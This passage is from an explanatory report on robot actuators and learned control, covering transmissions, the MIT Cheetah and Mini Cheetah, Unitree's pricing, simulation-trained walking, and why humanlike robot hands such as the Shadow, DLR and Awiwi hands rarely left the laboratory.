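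A spring between the gears and the finger reduces the shock. At a stiffness of 10 N·m per radian, the same collision produces just under 1 N·m of torque. But a soft joint responds slowly when the controller changes the force. Castro Ornelas and colleagues calculated that their finger needed a stiffness between 2.2 and 10.2 N·m per radian. Below that range the finger would respond too slowly, and above it a full-speed collision could break the gears. Gears alone were too stiff, so the team built an elastic ring into one of them.

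### Comparing the transmissions

The table compares the main ways of driving a joint. The entries describe typical products, and individual ones vary.

| Option | Strength | Weak point | Noise and cost | Fit with learned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary gears | Good, with 3:1 to 10:1 per stage | Play between the teeth, which adds up over several stages | Audible whine; cheap | Good at low ratios |
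| Harmonic drive | High torque in little space, often 50:1 to 160:1 in one stage | Thin flexible gear that shocks can damage | Fairly quiet; expensive | Friction is hard to simulate, and force control usually needs a torque sensor |
| Series elastic actuator | Depends on its gears | Slower response | Depends on its gears; extra cost for the spring and sensor | Safe to bump, but harder to model |
| Planetary roller screw | Very high pushing force | Needs precise machining and protection from side loads | Fairly quiet; expensive | Stiff, and hard to push back at fine pitches |
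| Hydraulics | Highest power for its weight | Leaks, valves and hoses | Noisy pump; expensive | Valve delay and oil temperature change the response |
| Artificial muscles | Low to moderate so far | Fatigue, drift, high voltage or slow heating | Nearly silent; few products to buy | Soft, but strongly nonlinear |

In a planetary gearbox, several small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. At low gear ratios, an outside push can turn the gears backwards, and the motor current gives a fair estimate of the torque at the joint. *X2-N* and the MIT Cheetah, a four-legged robot, use this estimate instead of torque sensors. This approach is usually called quasi-direct drive, although *X2-N* applies the term to ratios of 16:1 to 72:1, well above the customary limit of 10:1. Low gearing requires more current for the same joint torque, and *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) notes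 that high torque in such actuators strains the power electronics and causes overheating.

In a harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and presses the cup's outer teeth into a toothed ring. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring, so each turn of the plug rotates the cup by a few teeth. Precise industrial arms use these drives because they have almost no play. An arm with harmonic drives can still yield to a push if a sensor on the joint side measures the torque and the controller moves the joint accordingly, as in the lightweight arm of DLR, the German aerospace centre. But the joint reacts only as quickly as its control loop, and the first instant of a collision is over before the controller can respond.

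Series elastic actuators have a spring between the gears and the joint, and measure torque by how far the spring bends. The spring protects the gears but adds motion that the controller has to handle. Researchers working on ANYmal, a four-legged robot with such actuators, trained a neural network to imitate how the actuators respond to commands and used it in simulation, so that policies learned there would work on the robot. Springs in the joints may therefore be no obstacle to learning if engineers can record enough data from the real joints.

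Planetary roller screws turn rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load over many lines of contact, so a slim actuator can replace a bulky gearbox in a leg or forearm. A screw that advances 2 mm per turn and pushes on a 20 mm lever acts like a gear ratio of about 63:1, with the same effects on speed and reflected inertia.

Hydraulics deliver the most power per kilogram at the joint, but the robot also has to carry a pump or be connected to one. The hydraulic Atlas of 2014 used about 15 kW and cost well over a million dollars, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cheaper Joints and Digits Bring the Robot Revolution Closer* (2014). Boston Dynamics has since replaced it with an electric Atlas. At least one robot hand, made by Sanctuary AI, still uses hydraulics. Pei says the hand has fine force resolution but is complex and expensive and can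 leak.

### Motors compared with muscle

Human muscle pulls with about 20 N per square centimetre of cross-section (200 kPa), according to *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles*. A thigh muscle with fibres 10 cm long that pulls 4 cm from the knee's axis would therefore produce about 80 N·m per kilogram. The four actuators of *X2-N*, gears included, have peak torques of 56–121 N·m per kilogram. For large joints, electric actuators therefore match muscle in torque per kilogram, at least for short efforts.

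An actuator's continuous torque is lower than its peak torque. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) reports a design with 37.4 N·m per kilogram in simulation, about 68% more than a commercial actuator. In a simulated jumping task, this design raised jump height by only 8%. A large gain in torque density can therefore produce a much smaller gain in the robot's performance.

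Gearing can raise torque per kilogram by lowering speed, so power per kilogram is a fairer comparison. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) gives about 500 W/kg for muscle, 100 for DC motors, 400 for pneumatics and 2,000 for hydraulics. The figure for motors looks low for current hardware. If the torque of the *X2-N* actuators falls steadily from its peak at standstill to zero at top speed, their maximum power is a quarter of peak torque times top speed, or about 170–330 W/kg. That is still less than muscle, but the actuators' mass includes their gears, while the muscle figure excludes tendons.

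Motors compare worse with muscles at the finger than at the knee because they lose torque per kilogram as they get smaller. A motor scaled down to a quarter of its length loses half its torque per kilogram. A muscle loses none, because its force depends on its cross-section, so its torque falls with the cube of its length, as its mass does.

Artificial muscles might avoid this penalty, but most are far too weak for a hand. A tendon running 1 cm from the knuckle's axis has to pull with 160 N to produce 1.6 N·m. Human muscle needs a cross-section of 8 cm² for that, which the forearm can provide. *Fiber-Format Flexible Linear Electrostatic Motors* (2026) reports pulling forces of 1.0–6.5 mN per millimetre for thread-like motors driven by electric fields. A 30 cm length of the strongest would pull with about 2 N, so one joint would need about 80 in parallel. Other types are stronger or can sense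 their own deformation. HASEL actuators, in which electric fields squeeze liquid through flexible pouches, have driven a robot arm under feedback control, but they need high-voltage electronics, and their materials drift and fatigue.

### How a wrong choice shows itself

Short tests can miss overheating because motors take time to heat up. Suppose a 10 g motor turns 5 W into heat and can lose only 1 W through its surface. It warms by nearly 1 °C per second, and after a minute or two it has to stop or reduce its torque. A better-matched motor may last much longer and still overheat within a working day. *Ruka-v2* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) reports that the Wuji Hand, a compact hand with motors in its fingers, began to throttle because of heat after about 40 minutes of continuous operation. The wiping and typing trials in the DexDirect study lasted two minutes each, which is long enough to reveal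 a motor that overheats in a minute or two but too short to reveal one that lasts 40 minutes.

A robot whose motors overheat can do well in the morning and drop things later, with the same policy and the same objects. Logging the temperature of the windings shows whether heat is the cause. If the motors are hot, the remedies are more gearing, better cooling, a larger motor or a grip that needs less force. A brake or clutch also helps with long holds, because a motor that holds a load at rest turns all its electricity into heat. SRI International, a research institute, used electrostatic clutches to lock the joints of a low-cost hand.

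Gear damage usually follows a collision or a long period of heavy use. The joint clicks, skips under load or develops play, and in the worst case the motor turns while the finger stays still. A robot with position sensors on both the motor and the joint can detect this early, because the two readings diverge. If only the motor has a sensor, the controller calculates the finger's position from the motor's rotation, even when the finger hasn't moved, and the failure looks like a badly aimed grasp.

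Poor force control is the fault people most readily blame on the policy. *Physical AI* gives an example in which a position error of 1 mm, at a contact with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, produces a force of about 100 N. A stiff, highly geared finger can therefore crush an object when the camera is only slightly off. Friction hides the problem because overcoming it takes much of the motor current, so the controller cannot determine how hard the fingertip is pressing.

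An engineer can measure this friction with a kitchen scale. The finger presses on the scale while the current rises slowly to a set value, then again while the current falls to that value. If the scale shows 6 N the first time and 14 N the second, friction shifts the force by about 4 N in either direction. No policy that relies on motor current alone could hold a potato chip with that finger, but the same policy might succeed with a force sensor in the fingertip or with lower gearing.

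## Low-geared motors, cheap quadrupeds and learned walking

Leg joints, like finger joints, are hard to make both strong and able to yield to a push. But a leg has room for a bigger motor, and legged robots are the best-documented case of hardware improving before software did. The history only partly fits the usual account, in which MIT engineers built legs with strong, low-geared motors, cheap versions spread to other laboratories, and researchers then trained the robots to walk. One of the first robots to walk with agility after training in simulation instead had highly geared joints with springs.

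### The MIT Cheetah

Each leg of a galloping dog pushes on the ground with up to 2.6 times the animal's weight, for about 70 milliseconds. A robot leg that does the same must produce high torque, respond quickly and survive thousands of landings. In *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, Wensing, Wang and colleagues met these needs with the widest motor that fitted into a 12.5 cm space and a low gear ratio of 5.8:1. Without gears, the motor would have been 76 cm across. The hip and knee motors both sit at the hip, so the moving leg weighs only 0.85 kg.

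The Cheetah's rotor has about 90 times the inertia of the one assumed for HUBO, a humanoid with 160:1 gearing, but its reflected inertia at the joint is only an eighth as large, at 0.010 kg·m² compared with 0.085 kg·m².

Wensing and colleagues introduced the impact mitigation factor to measure how much this helps on landing. It compares the robot's effective mass at the foot when the joints can move with its effective mass when they cannot. For an impact in one direction, the factor is

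1 − (effective mass with free joints ÷ effective mass with locked joints).

A value of 0 means the foot lands as if the robot were one solid block, and 1 means the joints remove the impact entirely. The full factor combines all three directions as det(I − ΛΛ_L⁻¹), where I is the identity matrix and Λ and Λ_L are the effective mass matrices with the joints free and locked, respectively.

In the team's simplified model, a 32 kg body stands on a 3 kg leg, and the actuator acts through a 10 cm lever. With the Cheetah's reflected inertia, the effective mass at the foot is about 4 kg instead of 35 kg, which gives a factor of 0.89. With HUBO's, the effective mass rises to 9.7 kg and the factor falls to 0.72. In a 1 m/s landing on a thin rubber footpad, the peak force is about 2,000 N with the Cheetah's inertia and 3,200 N with HUBO's.

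Springs in the joints soften impacts even more. StarlETH, a four-legged robot with series elastic actuators, had the highest factor over much of the range of knee angles in the team's full models. But the Cheetah's factor was 90% of what it would have been with springs, while HUBO's was only 52%. Adding a spring as soft as StarlETH's to the simplified model cut the highest frequency at which the leg could readily control force from 80 Hz to 13.5 Hz. One cycle at 13.5 Hz takes 74 milliseconds, nearly as long as the shortest ground contact in the team's running tests.

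### Motor current as a force sensor

When the gearing is low, motor current gives a fair estimate of joint torque, and the force at the foot can be calculated from the joint torques and the angles of the leg. To test this method, Wensing and colleagues had the Cheetah bound across a force sensor set into the ground. After the first shock of each landing, the measured vertical force differed from the intended one by 14–23% on average, and the horizontal force by 24–34%. These errors are large for a measuring instrument, but the method was accurate enough for a robot that ran at up to 6 m/s and jumped over obstacles up to 80% as high as its legs are long. The robot also needed no force sensors in its feet, where they would have taken the impact of every landing.

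### The Mini Cheetah

The MIT Cheetah's actuators were custom-made and expensive, and its successor, the 41 kg Cheetah 3, took several people to test safely. Katz (2018), in *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots*, kept the design principle but used a $60–90 motor made for large drones. The parts for the finished actuator, including 6:1 gearing and its own electronics, cost about $300. Twelve of these actuators drive the Mini Cheetah, which stands about 0.3 m tall and weighs 9 kg (Katz, Di Carlo and Kim, 2019, *Mini Cheetah*). The robot's hardware cost less in total than one MIT Cheetah actuator.

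Katz compares the new actuator with the one in ANYmal, ETH Zurich's successor to StarlETH:

| | Mini Cheetah | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 6:1 planetary gears | Harmonic drive and spring |
| Mass | 0.48 kg | 1 kg |
| Peak torque | 17 N·m | 40 N·m |
| Peak torque per kilogram | 35 N·m | 40 N·m |
| Top speed | 40 rad/s | 12 rad/s |

The two produce similar torque for their weight, but the Mini Cheetah's joint turns more than three times as fast. It is less precise, with 0.28° of play in the gears and torque that varies by about 0.25 N·m as the motor turns. Katz considered both flaws unimportant for walking, because placing a foot to better than a centimetre is unlikely to matter.

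The Mini Cheetah did a backflip from standing, which Katz believed was a first for a four-legged robot. An optimisation program planned the movement, so the new hardware outperformed earlier robots without any learning. Katz then spent about a year revising the design and building ten more robots, partly to lend to other groups, as he recounts in *The Mini Cheetah Robot* (2019). In MIT's *Mini cheetah is the first four-legged robot to do a backflip*, he says the robot makes it easy to "just try crazy things", because it rarely breaks and is cheap to fix. *Stanford Doggo* (2019) gave other laboratories an open-source design with the same kind of drive.

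### Unitree's prices

The Chinese company Unitree took cheap legged robots into mass production. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, built a quadruped with low-cost brushless motors as a master's student. The company dates from 2016, two years before MIT assembled the first Mini Cheetah, so it did not start by copying that robot. Both projects benefited from existing motors that were cheap and powerful.

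The table shows Unitree's average selling prices, with the number of robots sold in brackets.

| Period | Quadrupeds | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38,600 yuan (2,403) | none |
| 2023 | 38,300 yuan (3,121) | 593,400 yuan (5) |
| 2024 | 32,300 yuan (7,136) | 260,700 yuan (410) |
| January–September 2025 | 27,200 yuan (17,946) | 167,600 yuan (3,551) |

At about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the average price of a quadruped fell from roughly $5,600 to $3,900. Lower costs explain part of the drop. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reports that the cost of a quadruped fell from 22,300 to 12,100 yuan over the same period, and that Unitree makes its own motors and gearboxes.

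The average humanoid prices exaggerate how much comparable machines fell in price, because the models became smaller. The 2023 H1 is full-size, while the G1, which Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* dates to May 2024, is medium-sized and started at 85,000 yuan. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that by March 2026 the cheapest humanoid, the compact R1 Air, started at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), and the cheapest quadruped at less than 10,000 yuan.

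### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

Researchers usually train robots to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and a formula scores the results. A simulated robot receives a command such as "forward at 0.5 m/s". Many times a second, the policy reads the joint angles and the body's motion and chooses a target angle for each joint. The score rises when the robot follows the command and drops when it wastes torque or stumbles, and the training program adjusts the policy to favour actions that scored well. Researchers use simulation because thousands of real falls would wreck most robots.

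The trained policy then has to work on a real robot, whose joints never behave exactly as in the simulation. The simplest simulated joint acts like a damped spring that pulls towards the target angle and produces its torque instantly. A low-geared motor comes close to this. In ANYmal's joints, the motor must first wind up a physical spring, and the delay grows with the torque. Katz notes that the actuator in these joints can follow small torque changes at up to 70 Hz, but changes of 10 N·m only at up to 24 Hz.

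Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this mismatch in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They trained one policy for ANYmal with ideal simulated joints and another with a detailed physical model of the actuators, which they had spent more than a week tuning. With either policy, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step.

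The team addressed this with the neural network mentioned in the previous section. It needed less than four minutes of recordings from the real joints, and its torque predictions had an average error of 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for the ideal joint. With this network in the simulator, training took at most 11 hours on an ordinary PC, and the resulting policy raised ANYmal's speed record from 1.2 to 1.5 m/s. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one nearly upside down.

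Robots without gears needed less preparation. Hwangbo and colleagues point out that an earlier team had used an ordinary physical model of the actuators to move a walking policy from simulation to Minitaur, a small quadruped whose motors drive its legs directly. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues had Minitaur learn to walk on the real machine.

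In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy for Unitree's A1, a 12 kg quadruped, by varying the friction, load and motor strength during training, without measuring the robot's motors. A second network learned to infer such conditions from the last half-second of movement, so the policy could adapt as the robot walked. The A1 crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs.

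Training also became much faster. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of ANYmals at once on a single graphics processor. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to a harder one, and one that covered less than half the required distance went back to an easier one. As the difficulty increased, the height of the stairs' steps rose from 5 cm to 20 cm. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty. An earlier policy that used terrain measurements to cross rough ground had taken 120 hours to train, although it may have been more robust. Rudin and colleagues still used a neural network to imitate ANYmal's actuators.

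In 2022 Gabriel Margolis and colleagues at MIT trained a policy that enabled the Mini Cheetah to run at up to 3.9 m/s. A hand-designed controller had already reached 3.7 m/s on the same model of robot in 2019, so most of that speed was possible without learning.

### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Humanoids are harder to balance than quadrupeds because they have two feet and a higher centre of mass. Even so, 16 of Unitree's H1s performed a trained group dance on Chinese television in January 2025, and the H1 ran at more than 5 m/s that year. In February 2026, 24 G1s and one H2, a newer full-size model, vaulted over tables and sparred in a televised martial arts show, according to Gasgoo.

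These performances show that present motors and learned controllers can produce fast, acrobatic whole-body movement. The robots followed a choreography on a prepared stage, so the performances are weak evidence of how often a humanoid would fall during a month's work in a cluttered building. They also don't show skill with the hands, which Gasgoo lists among the problems Unitree still has to solve.

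### Possible, or merely affordable

Learned walking did not require low-geared motors, since ANYmal learned to walk with actuators that were expensive and difficult to simulate. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a later version of the robot climbed onto a platform 0.9 m high. Katz had written in 2018 that ANYmal and StarlETH lacked the actuators for the most dynamic movements, such as high-speed running. That may still be true of running, but the parkour results show that better software could achieve far more with such actuators than earlier controllers had.

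There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that low-geared joints make the transfer from simulation easier. ANYmal fell at once without a model of its actuators, while the A1 walked without one. But Kumar and colleagues also trained the A1 with a newer method that used more variation and an adaptation network, which may explain part of the difference. A proper test would train both robots by the same method, with and without a learned actuator model. The advantage may also be modest, since ANYmal needed less than four minutes of data to train its actuator model. Its springs helped, because they measured the joint torques that the neural network learned to predict.

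Rudin and colleagues used a faster simulator to cut training from days to minutes on a robot with springs in its joints, so the speedup did not depend on low gearing. It came within about a year of the A1, which makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress came from cheap robots and how much from faster training.

The case for better hardware is stronger at high speed. Hwangbo and colleagues' fastest policy used ANYmal's full 40 N·m of torque and its full joint speed of 12 rad/s. Better software could therefore add little, and a much faster robot would need different actuators. Low-geared electric motors were one option and hydraulics another. Boston Dynamics' hydraulic quadruped, WildCat, reportedly reached 8.5 m/s.

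Low-geared motors clearly made it cheaper to take part in robotics research. A laboratory that can buy a robot for a few thousand dollars can risk testing a new policy that might make it fall down a flight of stairs. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, and Gasgoo says universities and research institutions are still the main buyers of the humanoids. Cheap robots probably sped up research by letting more people test ideas, although sales figures alone don't measure by how much.

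### Whether hands can repeat the pattern

Robot hands already have a rough counterpart to learned walking on ANYmal. Rudin and colleagues mention that OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and that the training took up to 14 days for turning a block and several months for solving a Rubik's cube. Learning can therefore produce some in-hand manipulation without a cheap, low-geared hand. If hands follow the history of legs, such a hand would mainly let more laboratories work on the problem.

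A hand is harder to build than a cheap leg. A quadruped can carry its motors in or near its body because its feet need none. A hand needs force at many small joints far from the body, and Katz lists fingers among the places where electric motors are at a disadvantage. The drone motor in the Mini Cheetah is more than 81 mm wide, and even the much smaller motors in Castro Ornelas and colleagues' finger were probably too bulky for a five-fingered hand.

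Fingers also tolerate less error than feet. The Mini Cheetah's torque ripple of 0.25 N·m produces about 1.25 N at the end of a 20 cm lever, which is negligible for a robot that weighs about 90 N. At a fingertip 8 cm from the joint, the same ripple would be about 3 N, three times the force at which Castro Ornelas and colleagues wanted their finger to give way. Katz noticed the ripple when he used the actuators to let a person feel virtual objects.

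The Mini Cheetah's gears can bear roughly four times the load its motor can produce, which leaves a margin for falls. The example finger in the previous section had a margin of two, and bumping into a table used up nearly all of it. A laboratory cannot try thousands of risky policies on a hand that breaks after a few hundred collisions.

Contact is the largest difference between learning to walk and learning to manipulate objects. A walking quadruped normally touches the ground with four feet. Each foot can be in the air, planted or slipping, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A hand with three segments on each of five fingers, plus a palm, has 16 surfaces that can touch an object. The same three states for each surface give 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Many of these are physically impossible, but the policy must still handle far more cases than in walking, and a small error in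 friction can determine whether the object turns or falls.

An object in the hand also moves, unlike the ground, and joint sensors alone do not reveal its position. A walking policy can work from joint angles, body motion and a rough estimate of the terrain. A hand may need cameras that can see past its fingers, or touch sensors in its skin, and a simulator has to reproduce those signals as well as the joint torques. Low-geared motors would make one part of that simulation easier, but they would not help the policy locate the object.

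## Why humanlike hands rarely left the laboratory

Laboratories have kept building robot hands since 1961, when Ernst's computer-controlled hand stacked blocks, but Brooks writes that none of the many hands modelled on the human one has inspired a design in real use. By contrast, Unitree was selling thousands of quadrupeds a year within five years of the first Mini Cheetah. The best-known humanlike hand has been on sale since 2005, and Pei puts its price at more than $100,000. The builders of these hands ran into several separate problems, and roboticists still disagree about which problem mattered most.

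### The main hands

Ernst's hand, the MH-1, ran on an early transistor computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *MH-1 mechanical hand*. In the early 1980s Kenneth Salisbury designed the three-fingered Stanford/JPL hand. The Utah/MIT hand followed a few years later and used compressed air to move four fingers. It measured joint angles and tendon tension but not touch, so Siegel studied a touch sensor to add to it in *Contact Sensors for Dexterous Robotic Hands*.

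| Hand | Date | Active DoF | Actuators | Fingertip force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford/JPL | early 1980s | 9 | 12 motors outside the hand | – |
| Utah/MIT | mid-1980s | 16 | 32 air cylinders outside the hand | – |
| DLR Hand II | about 2001 | 13 | 13 motors inside the hand | 30 N |
| Shadow Hand | on sale since 2005 | 20, including 2 in the wrist | 20 motors in the forearm | – |
| Robonaut 2 | 2010 | 12, plus the wrist | 16 motors in the forearm, plus 2 for the wrist | about 22 N |
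| DLR Awiwi | about 2011 | 19, plus the wrist | 38 motors in the forearm, plus the wrist's | 30 N |

Robonaut 2, built by NASA and General Motors, did leave the laboratory, going to the International Space Station in 2011 as an experiment. The parts for one Awiwi hand would cost €70,000–100,000, according to AZoRobotics' *German Researchers Build an Anthropomorphic Robot Hand*.

### No room for the motors

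A designer can put the motors in the hand, which makes it bulky, or in the forearm, which requires tendons. DLR tried both, and its Hand II has the motors inside. That hand is 30 cm long and weighs 1.8 kg, according to DLR's *Hand II*, while an adult's hand is under 20 cm long and weighs about half a kilogram. The later DLR-HIT Hand II has five fingers instead of four and weighs 1.5 kg, but DLR lists its fingertip force as 10 N, a third of Hand II's. Neither hand could turn the stiff lock in the earlier example, which required 50 N.

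Awiwi's motors are in the forearm, so its fingers can be slim and still press with 30 N. But the robot's arm then has to carry the motors as well as the hand. A factory that wanted to use the hand on an arm it already owned would have to attach Awiwi's forearm to the end of that arm.

### What tendons add

A tendon rubs wherever it bends around a pulley or through a sheath. If it bends through a total angle θ (in radians) against surfaces with a friction coefficient μ, the finger receives the motor's pull multiplied by e^(−μθ). With μ = 0.1 and bends totaling half a turn, 73% of the pull reaches the finger. When the finger moves the other way, friction reverses and the pull at the finger is 137% of the pull at the motor. The same motor current can therefore produce fingertip forces that differ by a factor of almost two.

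Tendons that stretch cause errors in finger position. A 30 cm tendon that stretches by 0.5% gains 1.5 mm. If it pulls 1 cm from the knuckle's axis, a fingertip 8 cm from that axis moves by 12 mm. Rob Knight, who has designed robot hands for two decades, argues in Humanoid.guide's *Interview with Rob Knight* that modern fishing line barely stretches over such distances and that his hands have run for months with little drift. His interviewer replies that tendons on working robots still drift every couple of weeks. Knight agrees that drift depends on the load and the routing, and calls tendons "a pain to assemble and maintain".

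Tendons also wear out faster on small pulleys, which bend them more sharply, and a hand has room only for small ones. When OpenAI fitted a larger pulley in the wrist of its Shadow Hand, the tendon there lasted more than three times as long.

### Breakage on contact

DLR's humanoid Justin, which has Hand II, could catch a thrown ball most of the time. Guizzo reports in *Researchers Smash Super-Tough Robot Arm With Baseball Bat* that when Justin miscalculated the path, the 80 g ball sometimes hit its outstretched fingertips and damaged the hand. Markus Grebenstein, who designed Justin's hand and later Awiwi, told Guizzo that stiff joints pass the shock through the whole structure.

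Researchers are limited in what they dare to try with a robot hand that breaks when it misses a ball. According to AZoRobotics, Grebenstein said "you can't learn without experimenting" and believed that expensive hardware had held the field back because researchers could not afford experiments that might damage it.

### High prices and few buyers

If a $100,000 hand lasts 2,000 hours, about a year of single shifts, the hand alone costs $50 per working hour, which is more than most manual workers earn. To cost $10 an hour, it would have to last 10,000 hours without a major repair. At these prices, even perfect software could not have made the hand pay for itself in ordinary work unless it was extremely durable.

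High prices kept sales low, and low sales gave suppliers little reason to develop better parts. *Mechatronic Design of an Integrated Robotic Hand* (Quigley, Salisbury and colleagues, 2014) notes that very few hands were for sale despite decades of designs. Knight compares hands with quadruped robots, which were first built with parts from other industries and now use parts made for them. Katz, for example, could start with a cheap drone motor. But no other industry needed finger-sized actuators of the right strength or flexible touch-sensing skin, so nobody was making them cheaply.

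Prosthetics offers only a small market for humanlike hands. According to Walsh in *Within reach*, about 41,000 Americans have lost a hand or a larger part of an arm, and by one estimate up to half of all amputees give up their prosthesis within a year. That market also gives designers little reason to make hands more dexterous. Knight says six degrees of freedom are enough for a prosthesis because the wearer's nerves provide few control signals.

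### Control that needed exact models

Until about 2018, most methods for moving an object within the hand began with a geometric model of the hand and object. A program calculated where each fingertip should touch and how hard it should push, and the hand carried out the plan, often without checking the result. Suppose the plan has a fingertip press with 5 N and push sideways with 2.2 N. The model assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5, which would let the fingertip push sideways with up to 2.5 N before slipping. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the fingertip slips at 2 N, and every later step starts from the wrong position.

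Feedback from touch sensors can correct such errors, but methods that used it also needed a reasonable model of the hand, which was hard to obtain because of friction and slack in the tendons. A better hand could have helped the planners, so this cause is partly one of hardware.

### OpenAI's Dactyl

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, a system that did not need an exact model. Dactyl used a Shadow Hand to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Once the block was within 0.4 radians (23°) of the target, the computer set a new one. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop, or 80 seconds without a success.

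The policy was trained in a simulator with reinforcement learning. Its score rose as the block turned towards the target orientation, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. The crude simulator applied torque directly to the joints instead of through tendons and treated the soft fingertips as rigid.

To make up for this, the team varied the simulation during training, as Kumar and colleagues later did for the A1 quadruped. For each attempt, the program multiplied friction by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. It also added delays, slack in the joints and random pushes on the block. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to each variation. After the hand had handled the block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from this memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller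 than average.

Training with all these variations took about 100 years of simulated practice, which the team's computers completed in 50 hours. A policy trained without the variations did equally well in simulation after three years of practice. On the real hand, however, it achieved a median of 0 successes, compared with 13 for the policy trained with them. A policy trained with the variations but without memory achieved 3 or 4.

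| Task | Median successes in simulation | Median on the real hand | Worst and best real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, located by tracking markers | 50 | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| Same, with one wrist joint locked | 50 | 28.5 | 9 and 50 |
| Block, located by three cameras | 33 | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |
| Eight-sided prism, located by markers | 30 | 5 | 1 and 27 |

Each real-world result comes from only ten trials. The team also tried a ball but never got more than a few turns in a row, perhaps because the simulation did not vary how objects roll.

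The hand worked inside a cage where 16 tracking cameras located its fingertips. The team did not give the policy readings from the hand's joint sensors, which were noisy and hard to calibrate, or its touch sensors, which were hard to simulate. This setup was useful for studying control, but a robot working in a kitchen would need another way to locate its fingertips.

Andrychowicz and colleagues name breakage as one of the project's main challenges. The wrist joint that moves the hand up and down broke most often, probably because it carried the largest load. Repairs took time and often changed how the hand behaved, so the team had to collect its results in separate periods. Locking the wrist joint more than doubled the median number of consecutive successes, although the two sets of trials were run at different times.

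### The Rubik's cube

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of variations. Training began with a single version of the simulation. When the policy did well at the edge of a range, such as with the largest cube so far, the program widened that range. The best policy trained for several months, and the whole project used about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

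Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to make the hand turn them. In each trial, the hand tried to apply a fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard for the hand as solving it. The scramble required 43 moves, of which 26 were quarter turns of a face and 17 were flips of the whole cube.

| Training | How the system read the cube's faces | Average moves completed | Reached 22 moves | Reached all 43 |
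|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Completing all 43 moves in 20% of trials corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per move. To finish the sequence with a factory line's 99.7% reliability, the hand could fail only about once in 14,000 moves. This scramble takes about as many moves to solve as any, so a typical cube would be easier. The 20% figure is also uncertain because it reflects two successes in ten trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56%.

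The researchers did not try to measure the real cube's friction or springiness for the simulator. The hand could still make several moves in a row when it wore a rubber glove or had some fingers tied together. For these tasks, learning therefore removed the need for exact models, which had held back the earlier planners.

The hand still needed a lot of work. Besides the larger wrist pulley, the team fitted better tensioners, which made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. To prevent damage, it also moved cables inside the fingers and manually set a torque limit for each motor. When the researchers ran the 2018 policy again, its median on the block fell from 13 to 2, presumably because they had since changed both the hand and the simulation. Their best new policy reached 42. Changing the hand can therefore make a working policy fail, but training on a wider range of simulated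 hands can overcome this.

### Awiwi and learning by trial and error

Grebenstein addressed the fragility of robot hands by building one, the Awiwi hand, that could withstand blows. Two motors drive each joint, and each motor pulls its own tendon through a spring. The joint stiffens for precise work when both motors pull harder, and the springs absorb shocks when the motors relax. *Approaching human performance* (Grebenstein, 2012) reports that a fast blow from a 500 g hammer did not damage the hand. The hand also kept its grip on an object when a 750 g weight struck at about 4 m/s. That weight carried about 6 J of energy, roughly three times as much as the ball that damaged Justin's fingers, although the two blows landed differently.

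The springs can also store energy and release it suddenly, which moves the fingers at about 3,500° per second, more than five times as fast as the motors alone can. But the hand needs twice as many motors as joints, so it is more complex and probably more expensive than one with a motor for each joint.

Grebenstein argued that such a hand would let robots use reinforcement learning, which depends on failed attempts, without fear of severe damage. Judging by Dactyl's training, this might take about three years of practice. Dactyl's own total was about 100 years because its training included simulated variations, which a real hand does not need. Ten Awiwi hands practising day and night would take almost four months and cost €0.7–1 million in parts. A large company could have afforded that, but most university groups could not. OpenAI trained its hand entirely in simulation, where failures could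 not damage it.

DLR used its robust hand for a simpler kind of learning. According to DLR, its robot used a stamping tool to punch the DLR logo into a business card at a trade fair in 2014, while a program adjusted the movement over repeated strokes. Robustness also matters after training in simulation, because the real hand still has to survive testing and then years of work.

### The case for simpler hands

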